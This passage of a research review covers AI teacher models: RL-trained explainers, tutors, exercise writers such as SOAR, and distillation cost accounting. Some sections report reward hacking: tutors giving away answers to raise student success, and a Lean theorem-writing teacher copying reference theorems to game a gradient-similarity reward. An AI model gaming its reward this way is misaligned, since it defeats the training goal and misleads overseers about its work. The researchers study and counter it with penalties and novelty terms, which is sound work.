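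With 1,000 examples the leads grow to 5.1 and 5.8 points, and the larger student solves four more AIME problems. The small student even did slightly better with 1,000 of the teacher's explanations than with 17,000 R1 traces. That is a large saving in the data the student needs, although the teacher itself had practised on all 17,000 problems. The advantage did not extend to every test. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the small student averaged 34.6% with the teacher's explanations and 36.1% with the traces. (Sakana AI, the company where the three researchers worked, announced the main result as 26.3% against 18.9%. Those figures match the small student's relative improvement, not its test scores.)

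Another experiment compared a model trained to explain with one of the same size trained to solve problems. The researchers trained a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter model in the usual way, for correct answers, and had it write traces. Each student trained on one kind of text and then went through a round of ordinary reinforcement learning. The student that started with the problem-solver's traces averaged 38.6%, below the 40.8% of a student that skipped the first step. The average was 43.9% when a stronger model had rewritten the traces, and 50.5% with the trained teacher's explanations. Part of that lead may come from the teacher having briefly imitated R1 traces to get used to its role, and from its having seen the solutions.

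The teacher's reward measures how the student reacts to an explanation in its prompt, which is only a proxy for what the student can do after training on it. To test this proxy, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations of every problem before its reinforcement learning began. They ranked these by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. Students with higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation above 0.89. The top rank alone produced 90% of the improvement that the R1 traces produced. The small model therefore already had much of the skill before reinforcement learning, and a good way to score its explanations was enough to find the useful ones.

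The teacher could also explain a kind of problem it had never practised on. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The teacher explained 16,000 solved puzzles, and a student that learned from those explanations did better than one that practised on the puzzles directly by reinforcement learning. But someone still had to supply the solutions, as with the teachers that start with the target weights.

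### Tutors that give the answer away

Unlike a written explanation, a tutor can respond to what a student gets wrong. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor through conversations with a student model about mathematics problems. After each conversation, the student attempted the same problem again several times, with the conversation still in its context. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate, minus a penalty if a judge model found that the tutor had revealed the answer or had been unhelpful in another way.

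With no penalty for giving away the solution, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor did so in 89.5% of conversations. A penalty of 0.5 reduced the improvement to 30.9 points and the leaks to 25.1%, and a penalty of 1.5 reduced them to 21.2 points and 5.4%. Every setting is a compromise, because stating the answer raises the reward for student success but also triggers the penalty.

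Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UCO* that a correct answer does not show whether the student understood the problem or echoed the tutor. They reward the tutor after every turn, partly for how likely the student is to respond correctly. But stating the answer also raises that likelihood, just as it raises the first term of the reward for explanations. To discourage this, they sort hints into five levels, from open questions to complete worked examples. They find the level at which the student is most likely to respond correctly, and give the tutor a bonus for a hint one level less explicit.

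*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changes the test. The title is a term from educational research for the problem that a student with too little help gets stuck, while one with too much learns nothing. The paper sets three conditions for a reward that favours teaching over telling. First, the test must measure transfer, so the student is given a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story, which makes the original answer useless. Second, the program hides everything the tutor wrote before the test begins, leaving the student only its own notes. Third, the tutor receives a fixed penalty if a judge model finds that it handed over the solution or made a false statement, however well the student did.

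The learning gain compares the student's success rate on the variant before and after the conversation, over 16 attempts each time:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

A student that goes from 4 to 8 correct attempts out of 16 has a gain of 0.33, and so does one that goes from 10 to 12, because each has closed a third of the gap to a perfect score. If the student gets worse, the reward is its new score minus its old one. Long-winded tutors lose part of any positive reward.

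Macina and colleagues used the same recipe for tutors of four sizes. The table shows each model before and after training. The last column shows how often an independent scoring model rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's in recorded mathematics lessons.

| Tutor's parameters | Learning gain | Solution handed over | Reply rated above the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.10 → 0.25 | 17% → 31% | 30% → 78% |
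| 9 billion | 0.22 → 0.25 | 23% → 25% | 38% → 82% |
| 14 billion | 0.19 → 0.21 | 98% → 32% | 70% → 71% |
| 27 billion | 0.22 → 0.29 | 9% → 9% | 82% → 89% |

For the three smaller models, the "before" values in the first two columns are unreliable, because many conversations broke off or contained empty replies. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model sent the student empty messages in 70% of its turns, and these could not reveal a solution. On a second set of lessons, training lowered the largest tutor's rating from 84% to 82%.

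The learning gain hardly separated good tutors from bad ones. Competent tutors all scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still reached 0.13 and 0.14. The smallest tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations without the penalty and 31% under the full recipe, but the gains were similar (0.23 and 0.25). The student can copy the tutor's steps into its notes, which stay visible during the test. Without the penalty, handing over the solution neither helped nor hurt the tutor, so training did not remove the behavior. Macina and colleagues ran each version only once.

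Leak rates from different papers are hard to compare. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the solution in 29% of conversations. Macina and colleagues report 93% for the same model, but they also count it as a leak when the tutor leaves the student only a trivial last step.

The trained tutors also picked up habits that nobody had specified. The largest tutor asked the student to justify a step in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, and stopped assigning independent work altogether. Macina and colleagues attribute the loss of independent work to the reward, which comes after a single problem and so can't reflect benefits that appear only over several.

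### Several kinds of student

A teacher that practises with one student may learn only what works for that student. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a teacher to adapt to students with different needs. Asking a model to play these students did not work, because the model benefited from much the same explanations whatever its role. The researchers instead put a filter in front of one small student model. The filter passes on the teacher's message only if the message keeps the final answer back and teaches in the way this kind of student prefers, for instance by splitting the problem into subgoals or comparing two approaches. Otherwise the student never sees the message, and the teacher gets a scripted complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan. The teacher has to work out the preference from these complaints. Its reward is the student's success rate with the conversation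 minus the student's success rate without it.

The student solved 36% of the test problems alone. With an untrained teacher, it solved 48.6%, averaged over seven kinds of student. A teacher trained only with students without preferences raised this average to 52.0%, and one trained with four kinds of student raised it to 69.0%. For the three kinds of student that neither of these teachers had trained with, the averages were 48.3% and 65.1%, respectively.

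The second teacher also did better than the first with students that had no preference, at 76.2% against 63.1%, even though the first teacher had practised with those students. This suggests that the second teacher had not merely learned to get past the filter. In a separate comparison of short replies, 96 high-school teachers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 79.6% of judgments, excluding ties. However, training made the model worse at locating a student's mistake, lowering its score from 37.1% to 30.3%.

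Xu and colleagues found that also penalizing blocked messages lowered the score on an independent benchmark of teaching, from 79.2% without a penalty to 66.0% with the larger of two penalties. This seems to contradict Macina and colleagues, whose tutor needed a penalty. The results probably differ because Xu's filter stops a revealed answer before the student can read it, so revealing it only wastes a turn, whereas Macina's student could read the answer and copy it.

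Both studies kept the student's weights fixed, so without the conversation the student performs exactly as it did before. The students in Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, by contrast, trained on the explanations and kept what they learned. A chain needs gains that last, whether they are stored in the weights or elsewhere.

### Students that learn from feedback

A student can also be trained to make better use of its teacher. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) had a student attempt a problem, receive comments from a teacher and try again, for up to four turns. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with extra information, such as the correct answer or the results of program tests. In the inner loop, which is the conversation itself, the student adapts without any change to its weights. In the outer loop, reinforcement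 learning changes the weights to make more conversations end in a correct answer.

After practice on 2,000 mathematics problems, the student's first attempts were about as good as those of a student trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then pulled ahead, and its lead grew over further turns, up to the ten tested. On a test that revealed mathematics problems piece by piece, the student solved 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.7% before any training. Practice on mathematics also helped it use feedback on programming, and vice versa. A stronger teacher gave more useful feedback during the test but made little difference during training, so a student can apparently learn to use feedback even when its teacher is no better than itself.

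*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. In one example, the untrained model received a precise correction and repeated its wrong answer. After training, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard applied mathematics when both received feedback. Although this training used only mathematics, the model's average score with feedback on three benchmarks of visual puzzles, programming and linguistics rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning left that average unchanged. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the improvement, since the study's checks on the teachers flagged a revealed solution in only about 0.3% of cases.

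The researchers also trained a student to predict the teacher's criticism. The student could then criticise and correct its own attempts, and did better this way than with feedback from a teacher that had the answer. Such training gives the student a lasting skill at using feedback, but Klissarov and colleagues note that their method doesn't yet turn the lessons of a particular conversation into permanent knowledge.

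### Weak teachers for strong students

A teacher may also be weaker than its student. In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to write instructions for students with 7 or 8 billion. These teachers don't see the answer. Their reward is the student's average score with the instructions minus its average score without them, so misleading instructions earn a negative reward. *WST* reports relative improvements of 98% on MATH-500 and 45% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A student can only improve by 98% if it first solved about half the problems or fewer. Being good at the task did not guarantee good instructions. GPT-4o-mini is more capable than these teachers but was not trained to teach, and its instructions slightly lowered the results on GSM8K.

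*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that advice from a small teacher model lowered a student model's score on tax calculations when the teacher was untrained, but raised it after the teacher was trained. The student attempts each calculation, the teacher comments, and the student revises its answer. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with the untrained teacher and 76.8% with the trained one. The same trained teacher raised the score of GPT-5.2, which was not used in its training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 problems, so this last gain is between four and five problems on average.

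A trained teacher helped less when a stronger student already had the knowledge. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written text, the teacher raised GPT-4o mini's score for similarity to a reference translation from 33.1 to 45.8, but raised GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues explain that GPT-5 had already filled most of the gaps on its own, and that its score was close to a human expert's 51.6.

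## Can a model write the exercises another model needs?

Explanations and advice help a student with problems it already has, but if those problems are far too hard, the student may first need easier ones. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, trained a language model to write such exercises for a copy of itself. Their method, Self-Optimization via Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning (SOAR), rewards the teacher only when the student gets better at real problems, which the teacher never sees.

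### Why learning stalls on hard problems

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under most existing training methods, a model learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts fail. Problems that the model solves very rarely are little more useful. If it solves a problem once in 400 attempts and makes 32 attempts each time the problem comes up, 92% of those batches contain no success. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) points out that, because the reward stays at zero, it also doesn't show which unsolved problems the model is close to solving.

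Many training collections contain problems that a model fails on every attempt. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts at each of 147 competition mathematics problems, out of 2,000. In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model never solved 146 of 601 programming problems in 100 attempts, even after several runs of reinforcement learning.

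Developers can add easier problems if they have a collection that leads up to the hard ones, but often no such collection exists. Sundaram and colleagues suspected that a language model could write one. A model that can't solve a hard calculus problem has still read many easy ones, and may be able to write simple exercises on the chain rule.

### One cycle of SOAR

Teacher and student start as identical copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The aim is to find teacher weights ω that maximise

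$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \pi_\omega}\Big[\mathrm{Acc}\big(\theta'(X)\big) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta)\Big], \qquad \theta'(X) = \text{RL-update}(\theta, X)$$

Here X is a set of exercises written by the teacher, θ is the student's weights before it practises on X, and θ′(X) is its weights afterwards. Acc is the student's accuracy on a sample of real hard problems. The student's practice is the inner loop and the teacher's training is the outer loop. Computing exactly how each of the teacher's weights affects the student's accuracy would require tracing its effect through every step of the student's training, which is impractical for a language model. SOAR instead uses only the change in the student's accuracy after practice as the teacher's reward.

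The teacher begins a cycle by writing 256 exercises with answers, and the program divides them into four sets of 64. The prompt lists broad topics such as algebra and geometry and prescribes a format, but contains no sample problems, because in early trials the teacher often copied them. The program discards exercises in the wrong format, but nothing checks whether a question makes sense or whether its answer is right.

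Four copies of the student then train on each set for 10 updates. All 16 copies attempt the same 64 hard problems, drawn from the training half of the collection. The reward for a set is the change in accuracy, averaged over its four copies because a single short training run is noisy. If two copies each solve one more problem than the original student and the other two solve the same number, the reward is 2/(4 × 64), or about 0.008.

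All the exercises in a set share its reward. The outer loop compares each set's reward with the average of the other three. With rewards of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, the first set is 0.027 above the average of the others, the second matches the average of the others, and the last two are each 0.013 below. The update makes exercises like those in the first set more likely and those in the last two less likely. The program then normally throws away all 16 trained copies, and the next cycle starts from the same student.

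If the starting student never changed, the teacher would learn only what helps a beginner. SOAR therefore replaces the starting student with a trained copy when the average reward over three cycles exceeds 0.01, which is less than one additional hard problem solved in 64. It picks the copy with the median score among those trained on that cycle's best exercise set, to avoid promoting a lucky run. From then on, exercises earn a reward only if they improve this better student.

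Sundaram and colleagues describe one run on HARP, a collection of competition problems. The reward passed the threshold around cycle 27, fell after the promotion because the old kind of exercise no longer helped as much, and passed the threshold again around cycle 86. During the run, the exercises changed from word problems and basic formulas to equations in algebra and calculus. The second promotion took about twice as many cycles as the first, but two promotions in a single run are too few to establish a trend.

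### What the exercises achieved

The researchers collected problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts: 719 from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and 1,428 from HARP. They used half for training and half for testing. Their main measure is pass@32, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

The untrained model scored 7.5% on the MATH test half, even though it had failed every one of those problems during filtering. Sundaram and colleagues explain that the model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 128 times, and that the test uses fresh attempts. If the model solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, there is a 73% chance that it fails all 128 attempts and the problem passes the filter, and an 8% chance that it succeeds at least once in the next 32 attempts.

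The researchers ran SOAR four times on each collection, for up to 200 cycles per run. They then trained new students on the hard problems and between 128 and 256 exercises that had led to promotions. The table shows pass@32 in per cent, averaged over several students. It includes OlympiadBench, a third collection not used to train the teachers.

| What the student trained on | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
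|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard problems, four times as many attempts | 12.4 | – | – |
| Hard problems and exercises from a teacher with a proxy reward | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Hard problems and SOAR exercises | 18.9 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 other MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

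(For OlympiadBench, the SOAR exercises come from the HARP runs. Those from the MATH runs led to 10.6%.)

On MATH, the exercises added 9.3 points to the result of direct training, while making four times as many attempts added 2.8. The exercises recovered 75% of the gain on MATH and about half of the gain on HARP that came from the full MATH training set, which people had written and checked. The promoted students reached 18.1% on MATH after a few dozen updates, having trained only on the teacher's exercises and never on a hard problem.

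A single attempt at a MATH problem still succeeded only 1.7% of the time, up from 0.5% with direct training. Results also varied a lot between students, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for the SOAR exercises and 7.4 for the additional attempts.

Training on 128 random MATH problems raised the MATH score more than training on the SOAR exercises did, and it required no search. Where suitable easier problems exist, developers might as well use them. But not every existing problem is suitable. Training on 128 random HARP problems raised the HARP score only to 8.7%, compared with 12.3% for the SOAR exercises.

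The comparison with four times as many attempts is also less strict than it looks. A SOAR run used 32 graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours, while training one student took about 12 hours on eight of them. The search for exercises therefore used 16 to 20 times as much processor time as training one student. More direct training would probably not have closed the gap, since test scores fell when that training ran longer. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how many students later use the exercises.

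### Useful questions with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check the exercises that led to promotions. It rated only 32.8% as having a fully correct answer, and 64.6% as well posed, meaning complete and solvable. One exercise was to find the area of a path one metre wide around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, and the answer supplied, 50, was correct. Another was to find the value of x from a single equation with two unknowns.

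The wrong answers probably did so little harm because of how the student is rewarded. It gets 120 points for matching the teacher's answer, and 10 or 20 for a different answer in the right format. If the teacher's answer is wrong and no attempt matches it, all the attempts earn similar rewards and the student's weights barely change, so the exercise wastes practice time without teaching the student anything false.

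The researchers conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers. Teachers trained with a proxy reward wrote correct answers for 55.5% of their exercises, yet their students did worse. But those exercises were also far less varied, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. A more direct test would be to correct the answers in the SOAR exercises and train new students on them.

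### Measured progress against a proxy

SOAR uses a grounded reward. For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with a widely used proxy reward based on difficulty. The reward is 0 if the student never matches the exercise's answer, and otherwise 1 minus the student's success rate. With 32 attempts, one success gives a reward of 0.97 and 16 successes give 0.5. This reward takes much less compute because the student only attempts the exercises and doesn't train on them.

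The proxy reward rose smoothly during training while the exercises became increasingly alike. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different concepts a set of exercises contains. For 128 exercises, the score was 34.9 for the untrained model, 32.0 for the SOAR teachers trained on MATH, 34.7 for those trained on HARP, and 10.8 for the proxy-trained teachers. Students of one of the three proxy-trained teachers made little or no progress on any of the collections. Some of the other proxy-trained teachers produced very good exercises, so the problem was partly reliability.

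The loss of variety may be due to how the two rewards score a set of exercises. The proxy reward averages over single exercises, so 64 versions of one ideal exercise earn as much as 64 different ideal ones. The grounded reward depends on how much the whole set helps the student, who soon stops learning from new versions of the same exercise. A difficulty reward also doesn't depend on why an exercise is hard. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *INFUSER* that a question can appear difficult because its wording is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong.

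Grounded rewards were very noisy in the experiments by Graves et al. and Omidshafiei et al. SOAR reduces the noise by training four copies on every set and testing them all on 64 problems, which is also why it needs so much compute.

Proxy rewards can still be useful if something else keeps the exercises varied. *OpenSIR* (2025) combines a difficulty target with a reward for variety. Without that reward, its teacher wrote repetitive problems. Average math accuracy was 29.6% when both the teacher and the student were trained, and 25.9% when only the student was trained.

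Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that the choice of reward matters less than a filter on what the student practises. They studied self-play, in which a model writes tasks and trains on them. Each task was to predict the output of a short Python program. Their filter admitted only programs that ran and printed the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under every reward they tried, even one that only checked whether the student's answers agreed with each other. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward.

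None of those rewards measured whether the student had improved, so the experiment doesn't test SOAR's approach. No program can check an open-ended mathematics question the way Python checks a program, and SOAR filtered exercises only by format. Its teachers still stayed stable for 200 cycles, which suggests that basing the reward on the student's improvement can partly make up for the lack of such a check.

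### Teaching without solving

Training made the teachers better at teaching, but they solved the hard MATH problems no better than the original model did. When a trained teacher wrote 128 new exercises, new students that used them reached 19.1%, about the same as with the exercises saved from the promotions.

Sundaram and colleagues think the original model already had the ability to write useful exercises. Some students did well with exercises from an untrained teacher, but the results were less reliable, and SOAR mainly made good exercises more likely. Cetin and colleagues similarly observed that an untrained model could already write useful explanations but needed a way to identify them. Working with larger models, Chen and colleagues found that a trained question writer with 8 billion parameters led to better results in mathematics and coding than an untrained reasoning model with 32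 billion.

This matters for chains. If teaching and solving are separate abilities, a student that has become better at hard problems won't automatically write better exercises, so a chain might have to train the two abilities separately in every round. SOAR itself is not a chain, because a promotion replaces only the student, while the teacher keeps its own weights and takes over nothing the student has learned. The experiment showed that learning to teach doesn't improve solving, but it didn't test whether learning to solve improves teaching.

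### Replications and cheaper rewards

The evidence for SOAR comes from one small model and one subject, with at most four promotions in a run. The method is also sensitive to details. When the teacher wrote the question first and the answer in a separate step, no run had more than one promotion, and students scored between 8.0% and 11.4% on MATH, close to the result of direct training. In the talk *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram mentions new results with 8-billion-parameter models that follow the same trends, but gives no figures.

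An independent attempt to reproduce SOAR failed. *CompassPlay* (2026) rebuilt the method for a 7-billion-parameter coding model. After a run of 109 processor-hours, the model's scores had fallen from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding tests and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics tests. This is weak evidence against SOAR. *CompassPlay* did only one run, for 20 cycles instead of 200, and departed from the original method in five ways, partly because no public code was available. The exercises were also programming tasks, while the hard problems that determined the reward were mathematical.

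The attempt does illustrate how little information the reward carries. Each cycle required 16 student training runs, but the 256 exercises received only two to four different reward values between them. *CompassPlay* proposes a cheaper reward that scores each exercise separately and needs no additional training runs:

$$r = \frac{\langle g,\, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

Here g is the gradient of the student's loss on a checked solution to the exercise, and g<sub>ref</sub> is the gradient on solutions to a few reference problems. If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, r is close to 1, and a small update on the exercise should also help with the reference problems. Liu and colleagues' teacher used a similar calculation that required the student's target weights, whereas the new reward requires only solved examples of what the student should learn.

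With 32 MATH problems as the reference, this reward led to average scores of 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% with a difficulty reward. A single run in which the model was not trained to write exercises scored 55.0% and 48.0%, so the difficulty reward did not improve mathematics scores.

The estimate of progress is still a proxy, and a teacher can exploit it. In a second experiment, the teacher wrote theorems for a student to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The teacher could see the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and copying it was an easy way to get a matching gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept the share of near-copies below 0.5% in later rounds. The teacher in SOAR cannot copy the hard problems because it never sees them.

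Chen and colleagues use a similar estimate in a larger system that writes questions from textbook passages, with 800 science questions as the reference. Over 100 rounds, the system raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning tests from 34.4% to 40.6%, compared with 38.9% for the best of four other self-training methods. The result supports rewarding usefulness over difficulty, but it does not repeat the SOAR experiment at a larger scale, because the tests were not limited to problems the model had never solved.

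Hiding the hard problems from the teacher prevents copying, but the teacher then has to discover by trial and error what those problems require. Jana and colleagues instead show the teacher a hard programming problem and ask for an easier variant. They keep the variant if the student solves it in 30% to 70% of attempts. The teacher then writes a harder version of that variant without seeing the original again, and the system rejects exercises that closely resemble earlier ones. Although the reward depends only on difficulty, the student eventually solved some problems that no other method in the comparison had solved.

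Easier exercises seem to help partly because of their connection to harder ones, not just because they are easy. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on chains of easy, medium and hard programming problems, each derived from the same hard problem, with training on unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The chains improved the model more on medium and hard problems.

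## Does training a teacher save more than it costs?

Training a teacher, like SOAR's resource-intensive search for exercises, is worthwhile only if enough students benefit from it later and no method using fewer resources would have helped them as much.

### The break-even point

Suppose training a teacher costs C, and the teacher then saves s on each student. The savings cover the cost after

$$N = \frac{C}{s}$$

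students. The cost of running the teacher reduces s. Take a student that needs 100 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to reach a certain score on its own, and 60 with a teacher that itself uses 10. Then s is 30, and a teacher that took 1,500 GPU-hours to train pays off after 50 students. If running the teacher took 40 GPU-hours per student, it would never pay off, although every student would still learn from less practice.

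Much of the cost of training a teacher usually goes into training the students it practises on. If a teacher practises on m students and later saves a fraction f of the cost of training each similar student, it has to teach m/f students to recover the cost of its practice. The step-size teacher in *Reinforcement Teaching* practised on 200 students. If such a teacher saved a third of each later student's training, it would have to teach 600 students to recover that cost.

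Reuse can change the result a great deal, as the table shows for the invented teacher that cost 1,500 GPU-hours.

| Later students | GPU-hours saved per student | Students needed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the practice students | 30 | 50 |
| Learning a new subject, where the teacher helps less | 5 | 300 |
| Much larger, at 10,000 GPU-hours each, with 5% saved | 500 | 3 |

A teacher saves the most when it can be trained on small students and then used to help large ones. There is some evidence that this works. Fan and colleagues' image teacher sped up a much deeper network than the one it was trained with, and the Reinforcement-Learned Teacher improved a student several times its own size. Teachers transfer less reliably to new subjects. For example, the step-size teacher did worse than a constant step size on CIFAR-10.

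The saving also depends on what the developer would use instead of a trained teacher. Many experiments compare a trained teacher with no teacher, but a developer can often copy from a stronger model that wasn't trained to teach.

### Copying a model's probabilities

Instead of only the texts that a model writes, distillation can use the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose a text continues "She poured the coffee into the" with "cup". Ordinary pretraining only raises the probability of "cup", and treats "mug" and "piano" as equally wrong. A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.3 and "piano" almost 0. The student learns to reproduce all these numbers by minimising

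$$L = -\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

where the sum runs over all tokens a, and p<sub>T</sub> and p<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and the student's probabilities.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, examined when this is worth the compute. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. Their accounting, slightly simplified, is

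$$\text{compute} \approx \underbrace{6N_S D_S}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{2N_T D_S}_{\text{running the teacher}} + \underbrace{6N_T D_T}_{\text{training the teacher}}$$

where N is a model's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on, with S for the student and T for the teacher. Training takes about three times as much work per token as making a prediction.

For example, a student with 1 billion parameters might train on 100 billion tokens, using a teacher with 3 billion parameters that was trained on 60 billion tokens. In units of 10²⁰ calculations, training the student takes 6, running the teacher takes 6, and training the teacher takes 10.8. If training without a teacher would need 15 units to reach the same loss, a developer who already has the teacher saves 3 units per student. A developer who has to train the teacher first must train four students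 before the savings exceed the 10.8 units used to train it.

The fitted formula predicts that training a new teacher for a single student always leads to a higher loss than ordinary training with the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues remark that the opposite result would have been strange, since it would mean that training through a second model works better than training on the data directly. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is more efficient, but only up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size, after which ordinary training catches up.

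Distillation therefore helps most when text is scarce. This fits what Kim and colleagues found: their student outperformed a teacher of the same design when text was limited but compute was not.

### When a better model is a worse teacher

A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation gap, which measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. As the teacher improves, its loss falls, but the gap eventually grows because the student can no longer reproduce the teacher's predictions. In an invented example, teachers with losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 leave imitation gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Their students end at 2.8, 2.7 and 2.8, so the second-best teacher produces the best student.

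Researchers call this the capacity gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues also report in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that a relatively small teacher often produces the better student. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each model can learn, which depends on both its size and how much text it has trained on.

How a teacher writes can matter too. In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six models solve the same 1,000 mathematics problems, then trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter student on each model's solutions. The table shows the students' scores in per cent. The average also includes scores from two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

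| Teacher | Average | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 43.6 | 15.8 | 78.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 37.3 | 19.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4 | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.9 | 7.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5 | 2.8 | 34.6 |

The largest teacher produced the weakest student. To find a good teacher without all this training, Jin and colleagues ask each candidate to restate some problems in its own words, then compute the untrained student's loss on the first 100 tokens. A low loss means the wording is familiar to the student. Teachers with a lower loss produced better students, but the loss on the opening of the actual solutions did not predict how good the student would be. Jin and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar step in a solution may be what the student needs to learn, whereas unfamiliar wording of the problem only makes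 learning harder.

Six teachers and one student are little evidence for a general rule. The student taught by Qwen3.6-27B also solved no AIME problems, so other explanations, such as solutions being cut off at the 16,384-token limit, are hard to rule out. Still, the test requires almost no resources, so C is close to zero, and the difference between the best and the worst teacher was 29 points.

### Grading the student's own attempts

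A student that trains only on its teacher's solutions never sees its own mistakes. If it makes an early error the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation it has never practised. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the student practises on its own attempts, but a single reward for a whole attempt doesn't show where a wrong one went wrong.

On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher grades every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in 2025, gives the token y<sub>t</sub> the reward

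$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where π<sub>T</sub> and π<sub>S</sub> are the two models' probabilities, given the problem and everything the student has written so far. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the reward is −3.0. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is +0.4.

In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what came before.

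On-policy distillation takes little compute because the smaller model generates each attempt and the teacher only has to process it once. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of language models. Reinforcement learning raised a student's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. That saves 16,120 GPU-hours per student, so even if a teacher took 100,000 GPU-hours to train for this purpose alone, using it for seven students would save more compute than training the teacher used.

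In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on the same test. It estimates that this took 9 times less compute than further training on teacher-written solutions, or 30 times less if the teacher still had to write them. Both estimates rely on an extrapolation of how many solutions ordinary distillation would have needed, and they cover only the step from 60% to 70%. Getting the student to 60%, including writing the solutions it trained on, had taken about seven times as much compute as the on-policy stage. The best teacher was a model of the student's own size, which worked slightly better than one with 32 billion parameters.

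The largest reported saving comes from a model that taught its own earlier version. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used it to teach the model it had started from. The student caught up in fewer than 10 updates, with 50 to 100 times less compute. This figure leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, so training a single student this way would take more compute in total than reinforcement learning alone. Thinking Machines Lab explains that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for strategies that work, while distillation passes on a strategy already found. In machine teaching, the teacher that already knew the switch point had the same advantage.

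Training a model to copy an earlier version of itself can be useful, because that teacher already exists and doesn't have to be trained. Training on a company's documents lowered one model's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. With the earlier version as its teacher, the model recovered to 83%, and its score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

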